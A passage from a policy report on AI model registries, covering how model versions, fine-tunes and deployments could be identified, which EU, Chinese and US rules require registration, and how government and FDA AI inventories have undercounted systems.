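A full configuration comes closest to describing what the hospital's software does. It includes the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. Each of the 120 organisations starts the year with one configuration, then changes the version four times and the instructions 12 times. This gives 17 configurations each and 2,040 in all, nearly three times the number of deployments. A regulator would learn little from most of the entries, because many record a reworded sentence.

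### Hard cases

The table shows whether each unit would produce a new entry. It leaves out agents because each one gets a new identifier when it starts, even if nothing has changed.

| Case | Hash | Version name | API name | Configuration | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update to the weights | New | Same | Same | New | Same |
| Compressed copy | New | Usually same | Usually same | New | Same |
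| Fine-tuned open-weight model | New | Up to the fine-tuner | Up to the fine-tuner | New | Same |
| Router between models | Several | Several | Same | New if it lists the models | Same |
| Changed system instructions | Same | Same | Same | New | Same |

A silent update changes the model's hash and configuration, but the deployer can't check either when the weights are on someone else's server, so the provider has to report the change. Outside tests like those of Chauvin and colleagues can only signal a possible change. Reporting every new hash would still miss faults such as Anthropic's server errors of 2025.

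Compression stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed copy usually behaves much like the original, so giving each copy its own entry would repeat the contact lens problem. The device rule suggests treating copies as one version while their performance stays within set limits. But the regulator should set those limits, because leaving them to labelers led to 64-item checklists and inconsistent numbering.

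She also has to choose the right test. Suppose the original makes 10 errors in copying 2,000 scanned dose tables and the compressed copy makes 60. The error rate has risen from 0.5 to 3 per cent, and that rise is about six times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. In a general exam of 2,000 questions, perhaps 20 involve scanned tables. On those, the original would make 0.1 errors on average and the copy 0.6, a difference too small to notice. A limit on general performance would let the dangerous copy share the original's entry. A hospital's registered purpose should therefore decide which tests apply.

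Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, fine-tune it without permission, and give the result any name. A hash shows that the resulting file is new but not which model it came from. The registry entry therefore needs a field for the parent model, just as device relabelers must record the earlier identifier. Otherwise, an official who finds a flaw in the original can't find the models derived from it.

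A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models, usually a small one for easy questions and a larger one for hard ones. ChatGPT worked this way when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025. If LetterBrief used a router, different letters could go to different models. The registry could list all of them, but only a log of each request would show which one dropped the decimal comma in the pharmacist's case.

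Changing a model's system instructions can be as dangerous as changing the model itself. If LetterBrief's maker tells the model to keep summaries under five lines, the summaries may leave out doses. That change belongs in LetterBrief's record, and Calder's entry should stay the same.

These cases favour separate entries for models and products, with fast-changing details in dated fields. Each of the five versions would have an entry under the provider's name for it, with the hashes of its compressed copies attached. Each of the 20 products and 700 deployments would have an entry with a dated history of the versions it ran. If each version change created a new deployment entry instead, the registry would gain 3,500 entries in the year, and 2,800 of them would be dead by December. Some of the dead entries in the Drug Code Directory accumulated this way.

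### When the law treats a modified model as new

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks), a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. Calder's 4.1 and 4.2 would therefore be one model if Calder built both from the same run. Anyone else who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. As an indicative test, the modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

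Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near that. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

where tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of which is 2.1 × 10²⁴. A hospital group that fine-tunes it on 10,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, or 170,000 times less than the threshold. If the group can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed one, which for most models is a third of 10²³. The group would still be about 2,600 times below it.

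The Commission wrote this test to decide who takes on a provider's legal duties, and its high threshold keeps those duties off small firms. The test would fail as a rule for registry entries, because the hospital group's version would have no entry of its own, even though the group may have trained the model specifically to change how it copies doses.

For AI systems in high-risk uses, the EU's AI Act separately defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Changing LetterBrief from summarising letters to recommending doses would qualify. If the maker had planned for routine model updates, a switch from Calder 4.1 to 4.2 might not count. A registry that relied on either EU test could therefore miss the change that caused the pharmacist's error.

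### Bills of materials and agent identifiers

Software companies already exchange bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a product. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. LetterBrief's bill of materials could list Calder 4.2, the current system instructions, and the program that reads scanned pages. An official could then search for every product that contains Calder 4.2 without asking each software firm.

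Device law supports this kind of nesting. Under the European Union rules, a component that counts as a device and is sold on its own has its own identifier, and so does a pack that combines several devices. Similarly, Calder 4.2 and LetterBrief would each have an identifier, and the bill of materials would link them. The link fails if the bill lists only "calder-4". The bill would also need updating whenever the hosted Calder model changed, even if LetterBrief's maker hadn't released anything new.

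The number of agents also makes registries harder to keep. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that machine identities, the accounts and credentials that software uses to act, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. They describe two technologies that could help identify agents. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes an "agent card" that states its capabilities, the kinds of input and output it supports and how others must authenticate to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka don't list the model version among the card's details. The second technology, a decentralised identifier, is a unique code that needs no central issuer and that an agent can prove cryptographically is its own. An agent could keep the same code after its operator replaced the underlying model, so the proof of identity wouldn't reveal the change. The US standards agency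 NIST began a project on agent identity and authorisation in 2026.

*IDs for AI Systems* proposed identifiers for individual running instances, which would let a hospital trace a wrong summary to the instance that produced it. A regulator does not need a central list of 8.75 million of them. Deployers can keep them in their own logs, each with a pointer to the registry entry for the deployment and the version it ran at the time. GUDID similarly leaves serial numbers to hospitals, which has worked poorly when hospitals don't keep them. *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance* (2021) attributed the limited effect of device identifiers to their absence from both health records and insurance claims.

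## Who must register, and when

Identifiers help only with models that someone must register. A regulator may define a version perfectly and still have no entry for most of Calder 4's 700 deployments, because the law exempts small firms, private companies or uses that seem harmless. Lawmakers therefore determine much of a registry's coverage when they choose which event triggers the duty to register, what threshold it applies above, who must file, and who decides whether a particular case is covered.

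### Trigger, threshold and filer

The duty to register can start with training, release, sale or use. Starting with training gives a regulator the earliest warning and covers models a company never sells, but it fills the registry with models the company abandons. Outsiders can observe a release more easily, though by then the company may have used the model itself for months. A duty triggered by sale could make Calder report its 120 customers, but the registry would miss the software firms' 600 clients unless those firms had to report too. A duty triggered by use would require the hospital to file, along with hundreds of others that have never dealt with an AI regulator.

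Thresholds are usually based on computing power, revenue or risk. A provider can estimate computing power before training ends, but the figure is a poor guide to harm. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Providers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶, about 16 times the example. If Calder 4 were the size of the example model, it would fall below both thresholds but could still misread doses in every hospital that used it. Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, and a revenue threshold spares small firms, but a small firm can sell a dangerous product. Risk categories are based on purpose, which matters most to the patient, but somebody has to interpret them.

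The information the regulator receives depends on who files. Calder knows its weights and versions, while the hospital knows what the model is used for and whom to phone at weekends. If only Calder files, the registry won't show what the model is used for. Having only hospitals file would mean each one must ask its software supplier which version it runs.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose the law covers 210 of the 700 deployments of version 4.2. If filers wrongly treat a fifth of those as exempt, 168 are left, and if a tenth of the remainder are never filed, the registry ends up with 151. It then lists 72 per cent of the deployments the law covers, but only 22 per cent of those a recall of version 4.2 would need to reach.

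### What happened when trial investigators judged for themselves

In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would consider only clinical trials registered before the first patient enrolled. From 2007, US law required registration for many trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates. Investigators still had to work out whether a journal's policy or the law applied to them.

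In *Registration of published randomized trials*, Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018) pooled 40 studies that had searched registries or asked investigators to find out whether published trials were registered. Of the 8,773 trials covered, investigators had registered an estimated 53 per cent (95% range 46 to 59). In the 24 studies that checked dates, only 20 per cent of trials were registered in advance. The registered share rose from about 25 per cent of trials published in 2005 to 52 per cent of those published in 2015.

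Some of the missing 47 per cent broke no rules. The law never covered certain trials, such as those of talking therapies, and others began before the journals' policy did. In eight studies that looked only at trials begun after 2005, an estimated 65 per cent were registered, with a range of 50 to 78. The review can't distinguish investigators who misjudged their duty to register from those who ignored it. It also covers only published trials, so it gives no estimate for unpublished ones.

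Large trials and industry-funded trials were more likely to be registered. Coverage in an AI registry would probably also be weakest among small software firms and the organisations that buy from them. About two-thirds of the registered trials were entered late, so a registry can look fairly complete years later even though entries were missing when people needed them.

### The EU database for high-risk systems

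The EU's AI Act lists eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, in which AI systems count as high-risk. Under Article 49, a provider must register itself and its high-risk system before selling it or putting it into use. Public authorities must also register their own use of a high-risk system before they start, but private deployers do not have to register.

The European Commission runs the database, and *Article 71* requires most of it to be public and machine-readable. Police and migration systems go into a closed section with fewer details, and systems that run critical infrastructure go on national lists. On the form in the Act's 2024 version, providers enter the system's trade name, its intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, whether it is still on the market, and the EU countries where it is available. They must keep these details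 up to date, but the Act sets no deadline for updates. The form has no field for the underlying model.

Suppose one of Calder's 20 software firms sells a product that ranks job applicants, and four of its 30 clients are public bodies. The database would hold one entry for the product and one for each public body's use of it. The 26 private employers would not appear, and a search for Calder 4.2 would find nothing unless someone filing an entry had chosen to name it. LetterBrief would probably not appear at all. Article 49 doesn't cover AI in products such as medical devices, which counts as high-risk by a separate route. If LetterBrief is a medical device, it belongs in EUDAMED, but if it is office software, it may belong in neither database.

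Providers can also classify a system in one of the eight areas as not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for somebody else's assessment. Systems in these areas that profile people are always high-risk. The provider must write down its reasoning before launch, show it to the authorities on request and, under the original Act, still register the system.

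In late 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that last duty in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole. The industry case is that registering a system that poses little risk costs money and protects nobody, but the provider alone has decided that the risk is small. The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026). Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* reports that the agreement kept the duty to register these systems but reduced the details required.

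Keeping a list of providers that claim the exemption makes their claims much easier to check. Suppose 600 providers claim it and 60 of them are wrong. With a list, an official can draw 150 at random, ask for their written reasoning and expect to find about 15 errors, giving an estimated error rate of 10 per cent, give or take 5 points. Without one, she would first have to find the 600 among all the AI products on sale. The list still omits any provider that believes its product falls outside the eight areas. Guidance might reduce such mistakes, but IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing it and then took comments on a draft until 23 June.

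### When registration in the EU begins

The amendments became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, and reports disagreed about how they affected registration. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk obligations in the eight areas. But Henning's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026) points out that the amendments did not change the date for the article on registration, which could mean that companies still had to register by 2 August 2026.

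Going by the Act's wording, Henning is right. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the final text, shows that the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for the parts listed in Article 113. The amended list postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 49 is in Section 5, so formally the duty to register began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's duty to set up the database began the same day.

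Until December 2027, though, the duty to register has almost nothing to apply to. The legislators postponed Section 1, which includes Article 6, and Article 6 contains both the rule that makes a system high-risk and the exemption that providers can claim. Under Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Chapter III has no single date of application, so the clause is unclear, but Orrick takes it to mean 2 December 2027. On that reading, a high-risk system that goes on sale in October 2026 doesn't have to be registered unless its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. Filing therefore probably begins in practice on that date, although only a court could settle the point.

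Companies that wanted to file earlier would have had nowhere to do it. Henning reported that the Commission would not establish the register until the second half of 2027. A site called the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* exists, and according to its welcome message, it is the official database and providers must register. But the site is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", and has no entries or filing form.

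The rules for products already on sale will affect the database's coverage for longer than the delay will. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned that companies have an incentive to launch their riskiest systems before the rules apply. An applicant-ranking product that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay off the database for as long as its maker avoids a significant redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but systems for private buyers have no such deadline, so the database could open with a large part of the market legally missing.

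### What other governments learn

Most governments have built little of this kind. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries. Their measure closest to a registry was oversight of data, supply chains and open-source models, and they found fairly stable arrangements for it in fewer than 30 per cent of the countries.

China has the longest-running system. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment. Companies must report changes to these details within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of ending a service. The 2023 measures on generative AI extended these procedures to chatbots and similar services and added a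 security assessment. At the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had 302 generative AI services on its national list. Local offices had also registered 105 applications that year that used a model already on the list.

China's separate track for applications lets officials link a product to the model inside it, which the EU form does not. The reporting deadline is also tight. If every filer met it, entries that changed four times a year would be out of date about 14 per cent of the time. But the deadline applies only to changes in the filed details, so officials hear of a new version only if it changes something on the form. The 2023 measures don't cover services that a company doesn't offer to the public.

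California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers must publish a report before they release a new model, and the large ones must also send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes nearly identical duties. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop or operate such a model in New York, and to renew it every two years. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California has no equivalent requirement and relies on officials to work out which companies the law covers.

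New York and California both let companies set the criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures, so Calder could release 4.2 as a minor update without telling either state. Developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

The federal government asks developers for access to their models instead of filings. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In October 2026, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the resulting framework as less voluntary than it sounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw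 its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers later versions of a model that officials have already seen.

| Rule | Who files, and when | What the government learns | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Providers before sale or use; public authorities before use | Product, purpose, status, countries | Filers must update details; no deadline and no field for the model |
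| EU notice for the largest general-purpose models | Providers, within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations | That the model exists and meets the threshold | Updates to the same model need no fresh notice |
| China | Providers of public services, within ten working days of launch | Service, type of algorithm, company's own assessment | Changes to filed details within ten working days |
| California SB 53 | Large developers, every quarter | Summary of risks from internal use | Company decides which changes count |
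| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, before developing or operating a model | Who the developers are, plus the same quarterly summary | Company decides which changes count |
| US framework of June 2026 | Developers who take part, up to 30 days before release | Access to the model itself | Unknown |

### Models used only inside the developer's company

Every developer is also a deployer, because it uses its own models internally. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI writes about 90 per cent of the company's code, and Kwon and Casper argue that internal uses can carry more risk than public ones. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which will comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Because customers and journalists never see it, regulators miss the signals that would normally alert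 them.

European law covers some in-house use of AI. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, so an employer that builds its own tool for ranking applicants would have to register it. A developer would not have to register a coding agent with access to its training systems, because software development isn't one of the eight areas. The rules on general-purpose models start when a provider places a model on the market, and nobody has tested in court whether internal use can count. Kwon and Casper think it often would, because a recital in the Act treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Even so, the EU's code of practice calls for detailed safety reports only when a model is released on the market. For a model that stays in-house, officials mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures and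 reports of serious incidents.

California and New York address internal use directly, through the quarterly summaries. Both laws also require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither defines that word. The summaries contain the company's conclusions without the test data behind them, and neither state has a way to verify those conclusions or check whether they are still accurate. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company has nothing to disclose if it considers each change minor. By the formula in the earlier section, a quarterly description of a system that changes every week is out of date about 92 per cent of the time, though a summary of risks may stay accurate longer than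 a version number.

Some laws give officials strong powers that they can't easily use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. Coverage depends on the size and use of a company's models, and officials can't demand those facts until they know the company is covered. A company could break the law for years with an unreleased model unless an employee spoke up. California protects some staff who do so, but New York's law has no equivalent.

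A broad duty to register internal models calls for caution because developers constantly make and discard versions, and a company may use the same system for real work and for testing. Requiring an entry for each version would burden ordinary research and leave the regulator with thousands of entries that became obsolete within days.

### Registering firms, models or deployments

These difficulties support the argument for regulating firms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes that argument and proposes triggers such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Officials can learn a large company's revenue or spending without knowing anything about its models, which avoids the circular problem in the federal bill. Once the law covers a company, the company's duties can extend to all its AI work, including models it never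 releases and versions that last a week. Few companies meet such a threshold, so a regulator could know each of them well and send inspectors, as nuclear regulators do. A company also can't escape the rules by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

A list of firms is also easier to keep complete, because a missing company of that size is conspicuous. The list still needs maintenance. If a developer's emergency contact changes every two years on average and the company reports nothing between New York's two-yearly renewals, the listed contact will be wrong about 37 per cent of the time. Yearly confirmation would cut that to 21 per cent.

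A list of firms can't support a recall. In the Calder case, the list would contain only Calder, and the official would still have to trace the 700 deployments and find out which of them handled doses. Firm-based registration triggers also miss the small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for hospitals, although its errors can hurt patients as badly as Calder's.

Registering models lies between the two. Five entries for Calder 4's versions, with test results attached, would let the official see which results applied to 4.2, but only deployment entries record the purposes. Deployment entries are also the most burdensome, with 700 filers or entries for a single model, and carry the highest risk of the losses that the trial registries suffered. That burden is easier to justify for a hospital than for an estate agent. According to a European Commission list of questions and answers,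 the Commission estimated when drafting the AI Act that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements under it. The EU database will record deployments only where public bodies use systems in the eight areas, so a private hospital group could use a flawed version at 40 sites without filing anything.

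## What existing AI inventories have recorded and missed

The EU database is still empty, so the evidence on AI registries comes from lists that governments and banks already keep. The US federal inventory is the best studied. An executive order of December 2020 told agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified, sensitive and research uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. The Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community are exempt. Each entry is a "use case", one purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI, so an entry roughly corresponds to a deployment.

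### The 2023 audit

The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, made an early check of these lists in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It compared the lists that 23 large civilian agencies had compiled for the 2022 fiscal year with the official instructions. Three agencies had reported no AI. The other 20 had listed 1,241 uses, but only five of those agencies had supplied complete information on every use.

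| Fault | Agencies | Entries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Left out required details, such as a contact or the stage of development | 13 | 346 with no stage |
| Gave a stage that was not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 |
| Listed research projects, which the rules excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Listed things they later decided were not AI | 2 | 15 at the State Department |
| Listed the same use more than once | 4 | At least 8 |

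Four in ten entries had no valid stage, and an official could have identified only 228 systems in use. The research projects should never have been on the list, so they were dead entries. They made up 22 per cent of the list, not far below the Drug Code Directory, where 28 per cent of entries were dead.

The five agencies with complete lists reported only 19 uses between them, or 1.5 per cent of the total. The auditors checked the lists against the instructions, not against the software that agencies were running, so they couldn't measure coverage. The Justice Department, one of the five, listed four uses. By 2024 the FBI, which is part of that department, listed 19, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Some of those were probably new, but Congress couldn't tell from four fully completed entries what the department had left out.

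Agencies blamed errors in their inventories on staff mistakes and unclear instructions. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a stage because none of the permitted answers fitted and the form had no "other" option. The State Department had included research projects because it expected them to go into use later.

GAO told 15 agencies to correct their AI inventories. In March 2024, the Department of Homeland Security sent its 2023 inventory as proof that it had done so, but GAO found that gaps remained.

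### How definitions change the totals

The government has since improved the form. The 2024 instructions defined five stages, from "initiated" to "retired", and the White House budget office (OMB) now publishes the agencies' lists as one file. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

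Individual agencies' figures, however, depend heavily on what the rules let them count.

| Agency | 2022 fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 18 | 425 |
| Energy | 117 | about 80 | 340 |
| Justice | 4 | about 240 | about 315 |
| Small Business Administration | 0 | No list published | 7 |
| All agencies | 1,241 | 2,133 | about 3,600 |

The 2022 figures cover only the 23 agencies in the audit and include uses that agencies withheld from the public, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, the near-total drop and later rebound in NASA's count plainly do not reflect its actual use of AI. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had started to include research and development uses it left out in 2024. Under the current rule, agencies leave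 out basic and applied research unless it aims to produce something for their own use, and reasonable officials can disagree about what that covers. NASA's 407 extra entries account for more than a quarter of the government's growth in 2025.

Agencies also differ on what counts as one use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), based on the 2023 to 2025 inventories and interviews with federal technologists, found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata, occasionally several times, while others didn't list them at all. Some listed the same tool separately for each office that used it.

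Outside analyses disagree on the size of the published federal AI inventory. FedScoop and Brookings report that it grew by about 70 per cent in 2025, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports that the total more than doubled. Brookings counts 41 agencies and ExecutiveGov counts 56. Agencies added uses to the 2024 inventory after its first release, which may explain part of the difference.

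### Filers who judge their own risk

The most important label for a regulator marks risky uses. Under the 2024 rules, the label applied if AI controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced that label with "high-impact", which applies only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. An agency that labels a use this way must test the system, assess its effects and monitor it, or stop using it, so officials have a reason to decide that the label doesn't apply.

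Labelled uses rose from 351 to 445 but fell from 16.5 to 12.3 per cent of the inventory. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those with the old label, 175 received the new one and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that triages threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for the decision. Across the whole inventory, agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they weren't.

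Two agencies within Homeland Security applied the term "high-impact" differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated a use as not high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all.

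A wider definition helps only if somebody checks how agencies apply it. A California law of 2023 required the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated system in state government, including systems that only assist a human decision on matters such as jobs, credit or criminal justice. The department relied on what each state body chose to report. It asked nearly 200 of them, and none reported a high-risk system. In 2025 the news site CalMatters pointed out that the prison service scores inmates on their likelihood of reoffending. The state's unemployment office had also used software to flag suspect claims, and in late 2020 it stopped payments on about 1.1 million of them. The legislature's analysts later estimated that more than half of those claims were legitimate.

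Federal officials are still narrowing the "high-impact" label. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact class, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so similar products would be on the EU's list but unlabelled on the US one.

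### AI inside purchased software

Agencies build only a minority of the AI they run. Most entries in the 2025 inventory don't record who developed the system, but contractors helped develop 72 per cent of the deployed uses that do. An agency may know a product's name without knowing which model it contains, as the hospital did with LetterBrief.

Staff can also use a system that their employer neither built nor bought. In 2021 GAO studied facial recognition at federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found that most did not track which outside systems their officers used, such as those owned by states and companies. GAO told 13 agencies to start tracking these systems, and ten had done so by November 2023.

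In 2026 some agencies published separate lists of commercial AI products for the first time, alongside their inventories for 2025. The lists include chatbots and the AI features built into Adobe's programs and iPhones. More than three-quarters of the large agencies reported that they had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. A single entry for such a chatbot records the purchase accurately but doesn't show the thousands of purposes employees use it for. An inspector would need to know that one employee may use it to summarise benefit claims, but not that another may use it to tidy up emails.

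### Lists that nobody checks on arrival

Agencies must describe their safeguards for every deployed high-impact use. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of these entries in 2025 lacked some of the required information. A web form with mandatory fields would have prevented most of those omissions. Some agencies also left out the permanent identifier that each use should have, so Brookings had to match entries by agency and name and could pair only about half of the 2024 uses with a 2025 entry. The rest may have ended, changed names or moved to another office.

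The U.S. Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It published its first in March 2026, two months late, listing seven uses.

Britain and the Netherlands have had similar trouble with their public registers. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template on which public bodies describe software that affects decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. That looks low, given that 32 of the 87 public bodies that answered a 2023 National Audit Office survey were using AI. The two figures don't give a coverage rate, though, because the survey counted bodies and the register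 counts only tools within its scope.

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, and filing was mostly voluntary. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations, when asked about their AI, had listed 433 systems they were using or trying out. Only about 5 per cent of these were in the register. This is the closest thing to a coverage figure for any of these public registers. It somewhat overstates the gap, because the 433 included experiments and internal tools that a public register might reasonably omit. The answers also show that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, since the organisations could name their systems when the auditors asked.

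### Yearly snapshots

The 2025 federal lists were originally due on 2 December 2025. After a 43-day government shutdown, the administration moved the deadline to 28 January 2026. The combined file came out in April, so its information was already several months old.

An AI inventory can miss projects that start or grow between updates. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported that the agency had not inventoried software it was piloting to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In January, the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot, and in July it announced an expansion of that work. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent.

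The agency could have included the pilot in the list it published in March, but that list covered 2025. An agency that followed the yearly schedule exactly could have left the pilot out until early 2027. The inspector general recommended that the agency update its inventory "at least annually", which would not have revealed the pilot any sooner.

Some agencies revise their lists during the year. The Environmental Protection Agency released its 2025 inventory on 10 February 2026 and posted new versions in April and May, as EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* records. Several other agencies made changes around an April deadline for high-impact uses to comply with the safety rules, and some removed the high-impact label. The latest file alone doesn't show which labels were removed.

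### A list that the regulator compiles itself

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices avoids most of these problems with filers because companies don't file the entries. Staff compile it from devices the agency has already authorised, mainly by searching the published summaries of those authorisations for AI-related terms. The FDA describes the list as "not a comprehensive resource" on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

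The method finds only devices whose makers used the expected words. Soon after the first version of the FDA's list appeared in 2021, Coombs and Kou searched the same public records for four phrases, such as "machine learning" and "neural network". They found more than 20 older AI devices that the FDA had missed, including an X-ray reader from 2001 whose summary mentioned a neural network. They also found devices on the list whose public documents never mentioned AI. Coombs and Kou had ties to a company that sells a competing search tool, but anyone can check their examples.

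The FDA adds devices to its list retroactively, so later versions can be used to estimate how many devices earlier versions missed. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, compares old totals with the version of 4 September 2026.

| Date | Devices on the list at the time | Devices authorised by then, according to the September 2026 version | Share listed |
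|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2023 | 691 | 807 | 86% |
| 13 May 2024 | 882 | 947 | 93% |
| 7 August 2024 | 950 | 996 | 95% |

These shares are upper limits, since the September 2026 version will also lack some devices. The trend is encouraging, but it is a poor guide to how complete the list was between updates. The FDA did not update the list from September 2024 until 10 July 2025, when it reached 1,247 devices (Lenz, 2025, *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*). The agency was authorising 235 to 335 AI devices a year, so the list lacked roughly 200 just before the July update.

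The September 2026 version of the FDA's list has 1,614 devices, the most recent authorised on 29 June, 67 days before publication. At that year's rate of about one authorisation a day, the list was already about 67 devices, or 4 per cent, short when the FDA published it. Figures quoted from the list can be even further out of date. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) still gave the total as about 1,450, although the list had passed 1,500 counting only decisions made by the end of March.

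A hospital can use the FDA's list to learn that a device contains AI, but not which model or version. Each row gives the device's name, company, medical speciality, type, submission number and date of authorisation. No field shows whether the device is still on sale, so nobody can calculate from the list alone what share of the devices are no longer sold. The lack of version information is becoming a bigger gap because makers can now agree a plan for future changes with the FDA and then update a device within that plan without a new submission. About 10 per cent of the AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs, and the date on the list stays the same however often their makers update them. The FDA has said it will look for ways to tag devices that contain large language models.

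### Banks, where examiners can ask to see the list

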